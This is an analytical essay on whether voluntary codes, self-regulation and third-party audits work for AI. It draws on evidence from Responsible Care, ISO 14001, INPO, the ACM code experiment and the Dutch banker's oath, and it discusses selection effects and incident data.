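# Self-regulation, codes of conduct and third-party audits for AI: how they are done and whether they work

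## The three instruments and how to tell whether one works

Self-regulation, codes of conduct and third-party assessment are ways to make companies act safely and ethically without a government writing and policing every rule. Advertisers, toy makers, chemical firms and banks used them long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. The three often appear together and people mix up the names. Self-regulation refers to who makes the rules, a code of conduct to what the rules are, and third-party assessment to who checks that companies follow them.

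Under self-regulation, firms or an industry body set rules for themselves, monitor whether members follow them and punish breaches, and no law forces them to do so. Under co-regulation, industry still writes or applies the detailed rules, but a public authority sets the goals and can enforce them. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes in consumer markets, places co-regulation on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), a law on audiovisual media, requires co-regulation to have at least a legal link between the scheme and the national legislature, and to allow the state to intervene if the scheme misses its objectives. Without that power to intervene, a scheme is not co-regulation, even if a ministry attends its meetings and praises the outcome.

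A code of conduct is a written set of commitments that a firm, a profession or a group of firms says it will follow. A technical standard is usually more exact and sets requirements that a product or process can be tested against. Neither is binding until a contract or a law makes it so, whereas binding law applies to a firm whether or not the firm agrees to it. A voluntary standard can later become law. The American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and according to the OECD, its successor became a mandatory federal rule in 2012.

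The terms for different kinds of checks come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that defines the vocabulary of testing and certification. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product or organisation. In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest as a user, as when a hospital tests a diagnostic model before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no such interest. A consultant who runs an internal audit on a company's behalf is still doing a first-party check, because the company directs the work. Government bodies are harder to classify. ISO/IEC list regulators who enforce consumer-protection law among the second parties, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts testing by government institutes as third-party assessment.

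Brundage and colleagues also distinguish between activities that press releases often conflate. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In a third-party audit, which can include both, a qualified outsider systematically examines evidence against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. If the outsider then states that the product meets the requirements, that is certification, whereas the same statement from the maker is only a declaration. Accreditation is a statement that an assessor is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC note that none of these statements carries a legal guarantee by itself.

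AI already has an example at each step from private rules to statute:

| Step | AI example | If the firm backs out |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own rules | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities in its models | No outside body can stop it |
| A promise to a government | The 2023 White House commitments | Embarrassment, but no penalty |
| Outside testing by consent | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release | The institute cannot compel access or block the release |
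| Co-regulation | The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The duties in the EU AI Act still apply |
| Statute | California's SB 53, which obliges frontier developers (the builders of the most capable models) to report certain grave incidents | It cannot; the duty is law |

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assessed six governance arrangements and rated the developers' voluntary commitments lowest because they rely on self-reporting alone. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no external body could require it to justify the change. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the point about Anthropic's revision does not depend on them.

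The steps overlap more than the table suggests. Third-party assessment has no row because it can be part of any step. A developer can invite an auditor in voluntarily, and New York City's bias audit law requires employers to use one. Statutes can also rely on self-regulation. The EU AI Act depends heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete duties, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how much industry influences both.

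### Why a firm would sign

Signing is optional and compliance costs money, but Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* gives three reasons why a profit-seeking firm might still act voluntarily. Some measures save money anyway, some satisfy customers, investors or insurers, and some may hold off a law or a lawsuit. The OECD adds reputation and learning, since established schemes give members training and a place to share information. In AI, Brundage and colleagues expect developers who pass rigorous audits to have an advantage in selling to governments and regulated industries.

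Avoiding legislation is probably the motive to take most seriously. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements. Critics of AI ethics suspect the same motive. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Wagner's warning about "ethics washing", in which companies embrace ethics as the soft alternative to regulation. A firm with that motive may still keep its commitments, at least while legislation remains a threat.

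The right comparison for evaluating a code also depends on why the firm signed it. If the firm signed because the measures are profitable, evaluators should compare the code with what the firm would have done anyway. If it signed to prevent a law, Harrison argues, they should compare the code with that law. A code that cuts incidents by a fifth is worse than no code if it displaced a law that would have halved them. Evaluators can't settle which case applies by asking the firms, because firms hoping to avoid regulation have a strong incentive to tell regulators that market pressure is enough to make them behave well.

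### Four things "effective" can mean

Take a code that requires chatbot makers to test, before release, how a model responds to users who talk about suicide. Someone who calls the code effective could mean any of four things:

- **Adoption:** chatbot makers sign it.
- **Implementation:** they write the tests, hire the staff and run the procedure.
- **Conduct:** a company delays or alters a model because of what the tests found.
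- **Harm:** fewer users come to grief.

Each link can hold while the next one breaks.

Adoption, implementation, conduct and harm each require different evidence. To measure adoption, an evaluator only needs to compare a list of signatories with a list of the firms that could have signed. Adoption matters because the total effect of a voluntary programme depends on both the number of participants and the average effect on each, as Coglianese and Nash (2016) point out in *Motivating Without Mandates*. To check implementation, an evaluator can read published policies, score them against the text of the promise, or send in an auditor. Showing that a programme changed conduct requires records of decisions and some reason to think the firm would otherwise have decided differently. Measuring harm requires counts of injuries, losses or rights violations, along with some measure of how many people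 used the system.

Most evidence on these instruments in AI covers only adoption and implementation. The best-known scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored companies between 13.3% and 83.3% on implementing their pledges. *The Moral Check* (2026), a review of 130 works on AI governance, found that most of the literature judges governance by process measures such as committee meetings and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model). The review also asserts a near-zero correlation between such paperwork and safety outcomes. That claim is too strong, because the review itself reports an acute shortage of studies that measure outcomes.

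There is some evidence that outside testing can change companies' conduct. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These cases don't show how often that happens, or whether the companies' own testers would soon have caught the same flaws.

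The gap exists partly because process is easy to count. Harrison describes the same pattern in environmental policy, where agencies report outputs (inspections, permits) more readily than outcomes (emissions) or impacts (damage to health). The larger reason is missing data. Of 137 voluntary environmental agreements that the European Commission studied in 1997, 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring.

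This problem is arguably worse for AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws that require companies to report AI incidents. Under the EU AI Act, reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a handful of frontier developers and a few kinds of severe event, also with no duty to publish. Researchers therefore rely on databases of news reports, and a raw count from those does not separate how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given use does harm.

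Mengesha and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their own case study, when they searched one public database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. For 2024 they found two matching entries and counted two harms. For 2025 they found twelve entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of that increase must come from three composite entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. An evaluator who took these figures at face value would conclude that chatbots had become thousands of times more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately and looking at harm per use. If use grows while harm per use falls, existing safeguards may be working, though an evaluator can't tell from the trend alone which safeguard is responsible.

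One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

### Selection effects

Even with good counts of harm, it would be hard to tell whether a code works, because firms choose whether to sign. In an invented example, some AI companies sign a safety code and others do not, and someone records the average number of serious incidents per company per year.

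| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Non-signatories | 8 | 5 | −3 |

Before anyone signed the code, the future signatories had half as many incidents as the others. That gap is a selection effect, meaning a difference between the two groups that existed before signing and so did not result from it. After the code, signatories have three incidents a year and non-signatories have five. Signatories could truthfully announce in a press release that they are 40% safer, but that would not show that signing made them safer.

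Comparing only the signatories before and after the code avoids that mistake but leaves another. Their incidents fell from four to three, which looks like success, but the non-signatories' incidents fell further without a code. Something else, perhaps better software or a new law, was probably reducing incidents across the industry.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group, which economists call difference-in-differences, avoids both mistakes. It subtracts the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories: (3 − 4) − (5 − 8) = +2. If the signatories had matched the others' fall of three, they would have ended at one incident a year. They ended at three, two more than expected from the comparison.

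The result assumes that without the code, both groups would have changed by the same number of incidents. That is debatable, since a company with four incidents has less room to improve than one with eight. If the same percentage fall is the fairer expectation, the signatories should have reached 2.5 incidents, and they fell short by half an incident rather than two. Either way, there is no sign that the code helped. Several years of figures from before the code would help test the assumption by showing whether the two groups had been moving together.

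Selection can make a code look worse than it is, as well as better. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, who studied two American climate programmes, note that the decision to join may be correlated with the outcome, positively or negatively. Coglianese and Nash report that firms in voluntary environmental programmes tend to be larger and to release more toxic chemicals than firms outside them, so a simple comparison of levels could make a useful programme look bad. In AI, early signatories of the White House commitments scored higher than later ones, but the scores alone don't show whether longer membership improved them or the most careful companies signed first.

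The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme shows how much these corrections can matter. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995, measured from 1988. By 1995 releases had fallen 55%, and the agency called the programme a success. Harrison found that more than a quarter of the fall came before the programme started, and that companies that never joined made more than a quarter of the reported cuts. Measured from 1990, participants cut their releases by 55% and non-participants by 36%. The 19-point gap amounts to 11% of all releases in 1990. Harrison puts the programme's own contribution below 11%, because the firms already under the most pressure to cut may have been the ones that joined, and because a treaty on ozone-depleting substances was forcing out two of the chemicals.

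That arithmetic was possible only because US law made factories report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined 33/50. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used those mandatory records for their own study of the program because they expected voluntary reports to be biased. Researchers studying AI have no equivalent register. They also have few companies to compare. A code for frontier developers may have only a handful of eligible signatories, and if nearly all of them sign, there are hardly any left to use as a control group.

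## What voluntary codes achieved in other industries

The best evidence on voluntary codes comes from American environmental programmes, because firms had to report their toxic releases. Those reports made it possible to check 33/50, and researchers have used them most often to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct. Like many AI pledges, Responsible Care followed a loss of public trust and relied on firms to assess themselves.

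### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

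*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, none of which specified a pollution level that firms had to meet. Firms had to keep reducing waste and releases, but each chose its own target, so even a plan to save office paper could have qualified. Each year, firms assessed their own progress and sent the industry association a report signed by their chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody.

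King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's pollution with the level predicted from its size and line of business. The 130 firms in the programme in 1990 tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They also tended to pollute more than other firms in the same line of business, and to work in dirtier lines of business.

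Membership did not make members catch up with non-members. After adjusting for size, sector and relative pollution, King and Lenox found that non-members' average yearly cut in emissions was 10.8 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while members' was only 1.7 points larger.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led outside critics to focus on firms that had not joined. If so, the code reduced pollution among non-members rather than members, which makes non-members a poor control group. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were in 1990. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly relative to similar factories, but the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left after 1990. So there is decent evidence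 that Responsible Care did not speed up cuts in toxic releases, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They needed an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no effect of its own on pollution at the plant under study, and they based it on the firm's other plants.

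An earlier draft of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow already has to do some of what Responsible Care requires, so joining costs it less. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, even without local pressure there. Any resulting change in pollution at the Louisiana plant should come from membership. The method fails if Dow transfers cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

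Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain, but neither the paper nor its earlier draft found an average benefit. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in a few.

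The code also covered safety, where the results look better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. Berchicci and King (2007), in *Postcards from the Edge*, had already suggested that studies of pollution might be missing improvements in things outsiders cared about, such as accident prevention. One plausible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while hardly anyone notices a plant that releases slightly more pollution each year. If so, a code without penalties may still reduce the harms that damage a whole industry's reputation.

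All these results describe the programme in its early form. In 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### Why the wrong firms join

Responsible Care suffered from what economists call adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the firms that least deserve the credit it gives.

Suppose a safety badge is worth $10 million to any company that holds it, because customers cannot otherwise tell careful companies from careless ones. Complying with the code would cost a careful company $4 million, since it already does most of what the code requires, and a careless company $12 million. If inspectors check compliance, the careful company joins and gains $6 million, while the careless one stays out because it would lose $2 million, so customers can trust the badge.

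Without inspectors, a careless company can sign the code, spend $1 million on paperwork and come out $9 million ahead. It gains more from the badge than a careful company that keeps its word. Once customers notice that careless companies hold the badge too, its value drops. If it drops to $3 million, the careful company loses money by complying and has reason to leave, while the careless one still makes $2 million. Economists distinguish this from moral hazard, in which a company becomes less careful after joining because the badge protects it.

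King and Lenox found that Responsible Care had dirtier firms in it from the start, but they did not find that dirty firms later joined in large numbers or that clean ones left in large numbers.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) used safety ratings to compare websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman blamed certifiers that issued seals without much checking. His comparison does not show that the seal made any site worse, but visitors who trusted a site because of its seal would have been better off ignoring the seal. Berchicci and King report that American ski resorts in the industry's Sustainable Slopes programme performed worse than non-members and showed no sign of catching up five years after the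 programme began.

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, points out that a programme whose members perform poorly may do more good than one whose members already perform well, provided that joining makes the poor performers improve. But membership then can't also serve as a mark of quality. Anyone who writes an AI code has to choose between improving weak developers and identifying good ones, or separate the two aims, for instance by letting any developer sign but giving a badge only to those that pass an outside check.

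### Programmes that could punish

Chemical distributors created a stricter code than chemical manufacturers did. As Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice*, the distributors' association suspended several members for missing the first deadline for self-assessments. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It began requiring on-site audits in 1998 and expelled nine more companies for refusing them. The association acknowledged the expulsions but would not name the companies.

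The manufacturers' association, by contrast, said it had expelled nobody, though some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. From 1994 it offered optional outside verification, which about half its members had taken up by July 2000. The verifiers checked only that a firm had a system. For example, they would confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked.

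The distributors were stricter because of pressure from their suppliers, the chemical manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check on their distributors, so each distributor faced a different audit from every supplier. A single credible audit was less trouble than many separate ones. Nash infers that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, who can lose business if they don't comply.

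Nash had no study of whether the distributors' code reduced spills or pollution. The closest thing to a test is Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade-association programmes. According to Berchicci and King's summary, the more successful programmes were those with their own sanctions. But the comparison covers only four programmes, all in different industries, and an association willing to expel members may differ from the others in other ways.

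ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, provides broader evidence. By 2010 some 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had joined. Like Responsible Care, it covers how a company manages its environmental effects and sets no limit on pollution, but it requires an approved outsider to certify the company, which Responsible Care did not do at first. Potoski and Prakash reviewed studies of the standard, including their own 2005 studies of American facilities. They report modest improvements in environmental performance in the United States, Japan, Turkey, Israel and India, and better compliance with the law in the United States and Mexico.

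Berchicci and King add that the certificate does not identify the cleanest firms. It is better evidence that a firm is trying to improve, or is improving faster than others. Buyers of AI products should probably read a management-system certificate the same way, and look elsewhere for evidence that a particular product is safe.

The favorite example among supporters of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. INPO's inspectors visit and rate each plant, and the chief executives privately learn one another's ratings, so a bad one is embarrassing. Insurers also consider the ratings, so a poorly run plant can cost its owner money.

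This system is backed by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked having its plant shut down.

No controlled study supports INPO's reputation. Every operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the commission was tightening its own rules in the same years. Rees's account is good evidence of how INPO obtained cooperation but much weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevented.

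### Whether the threat of a law helps

Firms may also act because they fear a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens who want a law must spend time and money organising for it. An industry can clean up just enough that the remaining gain from a law would not be worth the effort and expense. The easier it is for citizens to organise, the more the industry has to do to deter them. The researchers found support for this in American data. Toxic releases fell more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they took as a sign of a stronger threat of a law.

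The model predicts that firms will act voluntarily, but only as far as the threat of regulation pushes them. It also implies that each firm has a reason to rely on the others, which Berchicci and King describe as a social dilemma. If lawmakers judge an industry by its collective record, every firm wants the rest to improve but has little incentive to improve itself.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Those that had were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

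These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because Maxwell and colleagues wrote about the prospect of a new law for everyone, whereas Short and Toffel measured how regulators treated facilities under an existing law. The threat of regulation can get a company to sign a code, but someone still has to monitor what it does afterwards. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement, and the weak performance of past offenders suggests that self-regulation is least useful for the firms that regulators worry about most.

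### Five conditions, and how far AI meets them

| Programme | Who checked | Pressure on members | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before compulsory certification | Mostly the firms themselves | Private persuasion | No faster fall in toxic releases, but fewer accidents |
| Chemical distributors' code | Outside verifiers | Expulsion, and loss of suppliers | No outcome study in Nash's account |
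| ISO 14001 | Approved outside certifiers | Loss of the certificate | Modest improvement in several countries |
| INPO | Inspectors from an industry institute | Peer embarrassment, insurers, the federal regulator | Good reputation, no control group |

These programmes differ in too many ways to prove which feature matters, but they suggest five conditions that make a code more likely to work: outsiders can observe the conduct that matters, someone other than the firm checks it, breaches have consequences, firms share a reputation, and a regulator backs the scheme. King's list in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, also includes outside coercion and impartial checks, and adds a forum in which members can revise the rules as circumstances change. Such a forum seems especially relevant to AI, where a list of required tests can go out of date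 within months.

**Observable conduct.** AI meets this condition only in part. Anyone with access to a released model can test how it responds, whereas the neighbours of a chemical plant had no comparable way to check its conduct. But outsiders can't normally see how a developer trained the model, how well it secures the model, or how it uses unreleased models. AI also has no unit of harm, comparable to a pound of arsenic, that every company must report in the same way. Observation is also not enough by itself. American chemical firms' toxic releases were on public record throughout the 1990s, yet Responsible Care's members improved no faster than before.

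**Outside monitoring** exists in AI, but mostly with the developers' permission. The UK AI Security Institute cannot insist on access, so its testing is closer to the optional verification of Responsible Care than to the distributors' compulsory audits. The obvious danger is adverse selection. If developers can decline a test or keep a bad result private, the good results that some publish are weak evidence about the rest.

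**Credible sanctions** are largely missing from purely voluntary AI commitments, since a developer that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment. Expulsion from an association of AI companies would hurt only if membership were valuable. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another, as King and Lenox note of trade associations in general. The distributors' example suggests it would work better for governments, hospitals and banks to refuse to buy from developers that fail an audit. That would not affect models that a company uses only internally.

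**Shared reputation** is where the comparison is hardest to judge. Nash observes that codes tend to appear in industries that sell to other manufacturers and whose companies the public lumps together. Drug companies, which people know through products that help them, saw no need for one. Leading AI developers sell directly to the public under famous names, so a scandal at one may send customers to another. But a serious enough accident could bring new laws for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. Developers therefore have a stronger common interest in preventing disasters than in preventing smaller, scattered harms such as bad advice or biased decisions. Responsible Care's record on accidents and pollution is consistent with this, if the explanation given above is right.

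Whether a regulator backs up voluntary AI commitments varies by place and subject. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has binding duties behind it, and California's SB 53 has made some reporting compulsory. Where no statute covers a matter, a voluntary commitment has no backing comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant based on what INPO told it.

Even where AI has a regulator, INPO's record probably overstates how well self-regulation would work. Frontier developers, like nuclear operators, are few enough to know one another well. But King and Lenox point out that regulation had reduced economic competition among the operators, so a utility that spent longer on safety did not lose its customers to a faster rival. An AI developer that delays a model to work on safety might lose customers that way.

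## Adopting an ethics code in a profession or a company

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of statements of AI ethics principles. These mostly named values, such as fairness and transparency, and engineers and managers had to work out what those values meant for a product. The statements were less specific than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which listed more than 100 management practices.

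### What the principles agreed on

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 AI ethics guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain accounted for 34, and none came from an individual African or South American country. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

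The documents differed much more on what the words meant. Transparency could mean publishing source code, or disclosing how a company used data, what its systems could not do, or how much it had invested in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility. Different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they even differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

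Jobin and colleagues also note that the principles can conflict. A developer may need more data about more kinds of people to make a model less biased, but collecting it can reduce people's control over their personal information. A company that has promised both fairness and privacy still has to decide whether to collect the data, and it can cite its principles to defend either decision.

### Testing a code on software developers

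The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018. It intends the code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code does this.

The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then read 11 short scenarios about matters such as reporting problems,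 collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it. The code could have improved many of those answers, but it could hardly have improved the students' answers to another vignette, about taking an employer's data home, because nearly all the students in both groups gave the careful answer.

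The experiment is narrower than its title suggests, because the control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics. The comparison therefore shows only what the ACM's text added to that message. In the vignette on user data, 52% of students who had seen the code picked one answer, against 35% of those who had not. Among professionals, the figures were 59% and 46%. With 11 vignettes and small samples, gaps like these can arise by chance, but a study of this size could also have missed a real effect.

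Participants also reported what they would do in a hypothetical company with no boss, deadline or disciplinary procedure. The result is decent evidence that showing developers a code once does little, but we can learn almost nothing from it about a code that a company builds into its reviews and enforces.

Critics of AI ethics have relied heavily on this one experiment. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) all cite it. Nobody appears to have replicated it directly, but it was modelled on a 1998 study of business students that also found no significant effect.

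The study did find that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about notorious cases may work better than giving them a code. But students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

Developers now write ethical rules for AI coding agents as well as for one another. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 instruction files for these agents from 8,893 public software projects. They found statements matching at least one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. These counts are generous, because they include rules that developers may have written simply as good engineering practice. Whether the agents follow these rules is untested. Testing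 this should be easier with agents than with people, because a researcher can give an agent the same task hundreds of times, with and without the rule.

### What makes a company's code work

Companies in other industries have had codes for much longer, and the research on them is extensive but inconsistent. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, a 2008 review by Kaptein and Schwartz, covers 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% no significant one, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

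The studies measured such different things that their combined results shouldn't be read as a one-in-three chance that a code will work. Most asked people for their impressions, and those studies tended to be favourable. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Only four studies used more objective data, such as legal actions or recorded damage. At Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after a new code, though something else may have caused the fall. A study of 485 American manufacturers found no significant link between having a code and facing civil action from regulators. That result is hard to interpret, because a company that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code.

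Enforcement and support seem to matter more than having a written code. One experiment in the review found that codes influenced students only when sanctions were attached. A 1994 survey found that employees had worse perceptions of ethics at work where the company had only a code, and better ones where it also had training and an ethics office. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) found that having a code explained very little of the variation in the unethical behaviour people observed. Adding the code's content, how well the company communicated it and whether managers supported it raised the share explained to 32%. These findings are mostly correlations, and a company that enforces its code is probably better run in other ways.

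Codes also face the old objection that good people do not need them and bad people ignore them. *Good apples in good barrels* reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do, which gives the objection some support.

The best evidence that a code can change real decisions comes from Dutch banks. Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone in the financial sector to swear an oath that includes putting the customer's interests first, and employees who break it can be disciplined. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained testers posing as customers to 201 bank branches. Each tester asked about borrowing €8,000 for a car while holding €12,000 in savings. Using the savings would have avoided interest and fees and left a sensible reserve, but a loan was more profitable for the bank.

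Without a reminder of their oath, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan, which was the wrong product. When the tester first mentioned the oath and asked what it was for, the share fell to 29.9%. Asking how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath, had no such effect. Because all the advisers were under oath, the experiment measured the effect of the reminder, not of the oath itself.

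Several differences between the bankers and the ACM's participants could explain the contrast. The bankers had made a personal promise backed by law, and the reminder came from the person their advice would affect. An oath's wording may also matter. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, 21,506 people played an online tax game after taking one of 21 honesty oaths or none. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven did not raise it significantly.

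### From a principle to a product decision

Suppose a lender adopts a principle of fairness and then builds a model to screen loan applicants. The principle won't affect the model unless someone turns it into a test, such as a maximum gap between groups in the rate of wrongful rejections. Someone must then run the test while there is still time to retrain the model, and someone must be able to postpone the launch if the model fails. Managers whose bonuses depend on the launch date will resist a delay, and an engineer who reports a bad result needs to know that they won't be fired for it.

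More companies now give a department primary responsibility for AI governance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey of business leaders, run with McKinsey, that covers many regions but not China. The share of organisations in which no department had this responsibility fell from 9% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, and the share without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Information security teams had primary responsibility most often, in 21% of organisations. Specialist AI governance roles had it in 17%, up from 14%, and internal audit or ethics teams in only 5%. A security team may be good at preventing data leaks but know little about what a fair rejection rate would be.

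A company can have a policy without having a working review. The survey's average was 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means a company is still integrating its practices and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), based on interviews with seven practitioners and a survey of 51, likewise found that companies were not putting ethical guidelines into practice in day-to-day development. An earlier survey of 100 AI practitioners, which Gao and colleagues cite, found that most knew about AI ethics but had trouble applying it.

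Reviewers also focus on different issues from those the principles emphasised. Fairness appeared in 68 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, but only 30% of organisations in the 2025 survey considered equity and fairness a relevant risk. 22% were actively working to reduce it, down from 29% a year earlier, while 71% were working on inaccuracy and 61% on cybersecurity. Some of these companies may use AI only for tasks where fairness hardly arises. Inaccuracy and security breaches also cost the company money directly, whereas unfairness mostly harms other people.

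Giving an ethics board or reviewer the power to stop a release is probably the most important step and the least documented. No comparable survey seems to count how many have it. If an internal board can only advise, the managers who want to ship the product still make the decision. Anyone judging such a board should ask who can overrule it, whether that person must give reasons in writing, and when the board last delayed a release.

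Incentives can remain after a direct attempt to remove them. The Netherlands had banned commissions for financial advisers before the banker's oath experiment, but Weitzel and Kirchler note that performance targets and promotion prospects could still reward advisers for selling loans. An AI company that pays its product team for growth and its ethics team for finding problems should expect similar pressure.

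**Protection for people who object** has to be believable. In a 1982 experiment that Kaptein and Schwartz describe, a boss asked participants to sign a report containing a major error in the project's favour and to destroy the correct figures. Some participants learned that the company's code guaranteed amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior. Their decisions differed by only three percentage points from those of participants whose code did not cover the situation. At Volkswagen, engineers complained to management about the cheating software but never went to the authorities. People are likely to trust a promise of protection more if they can take their objections to someone outside their own chain of command.

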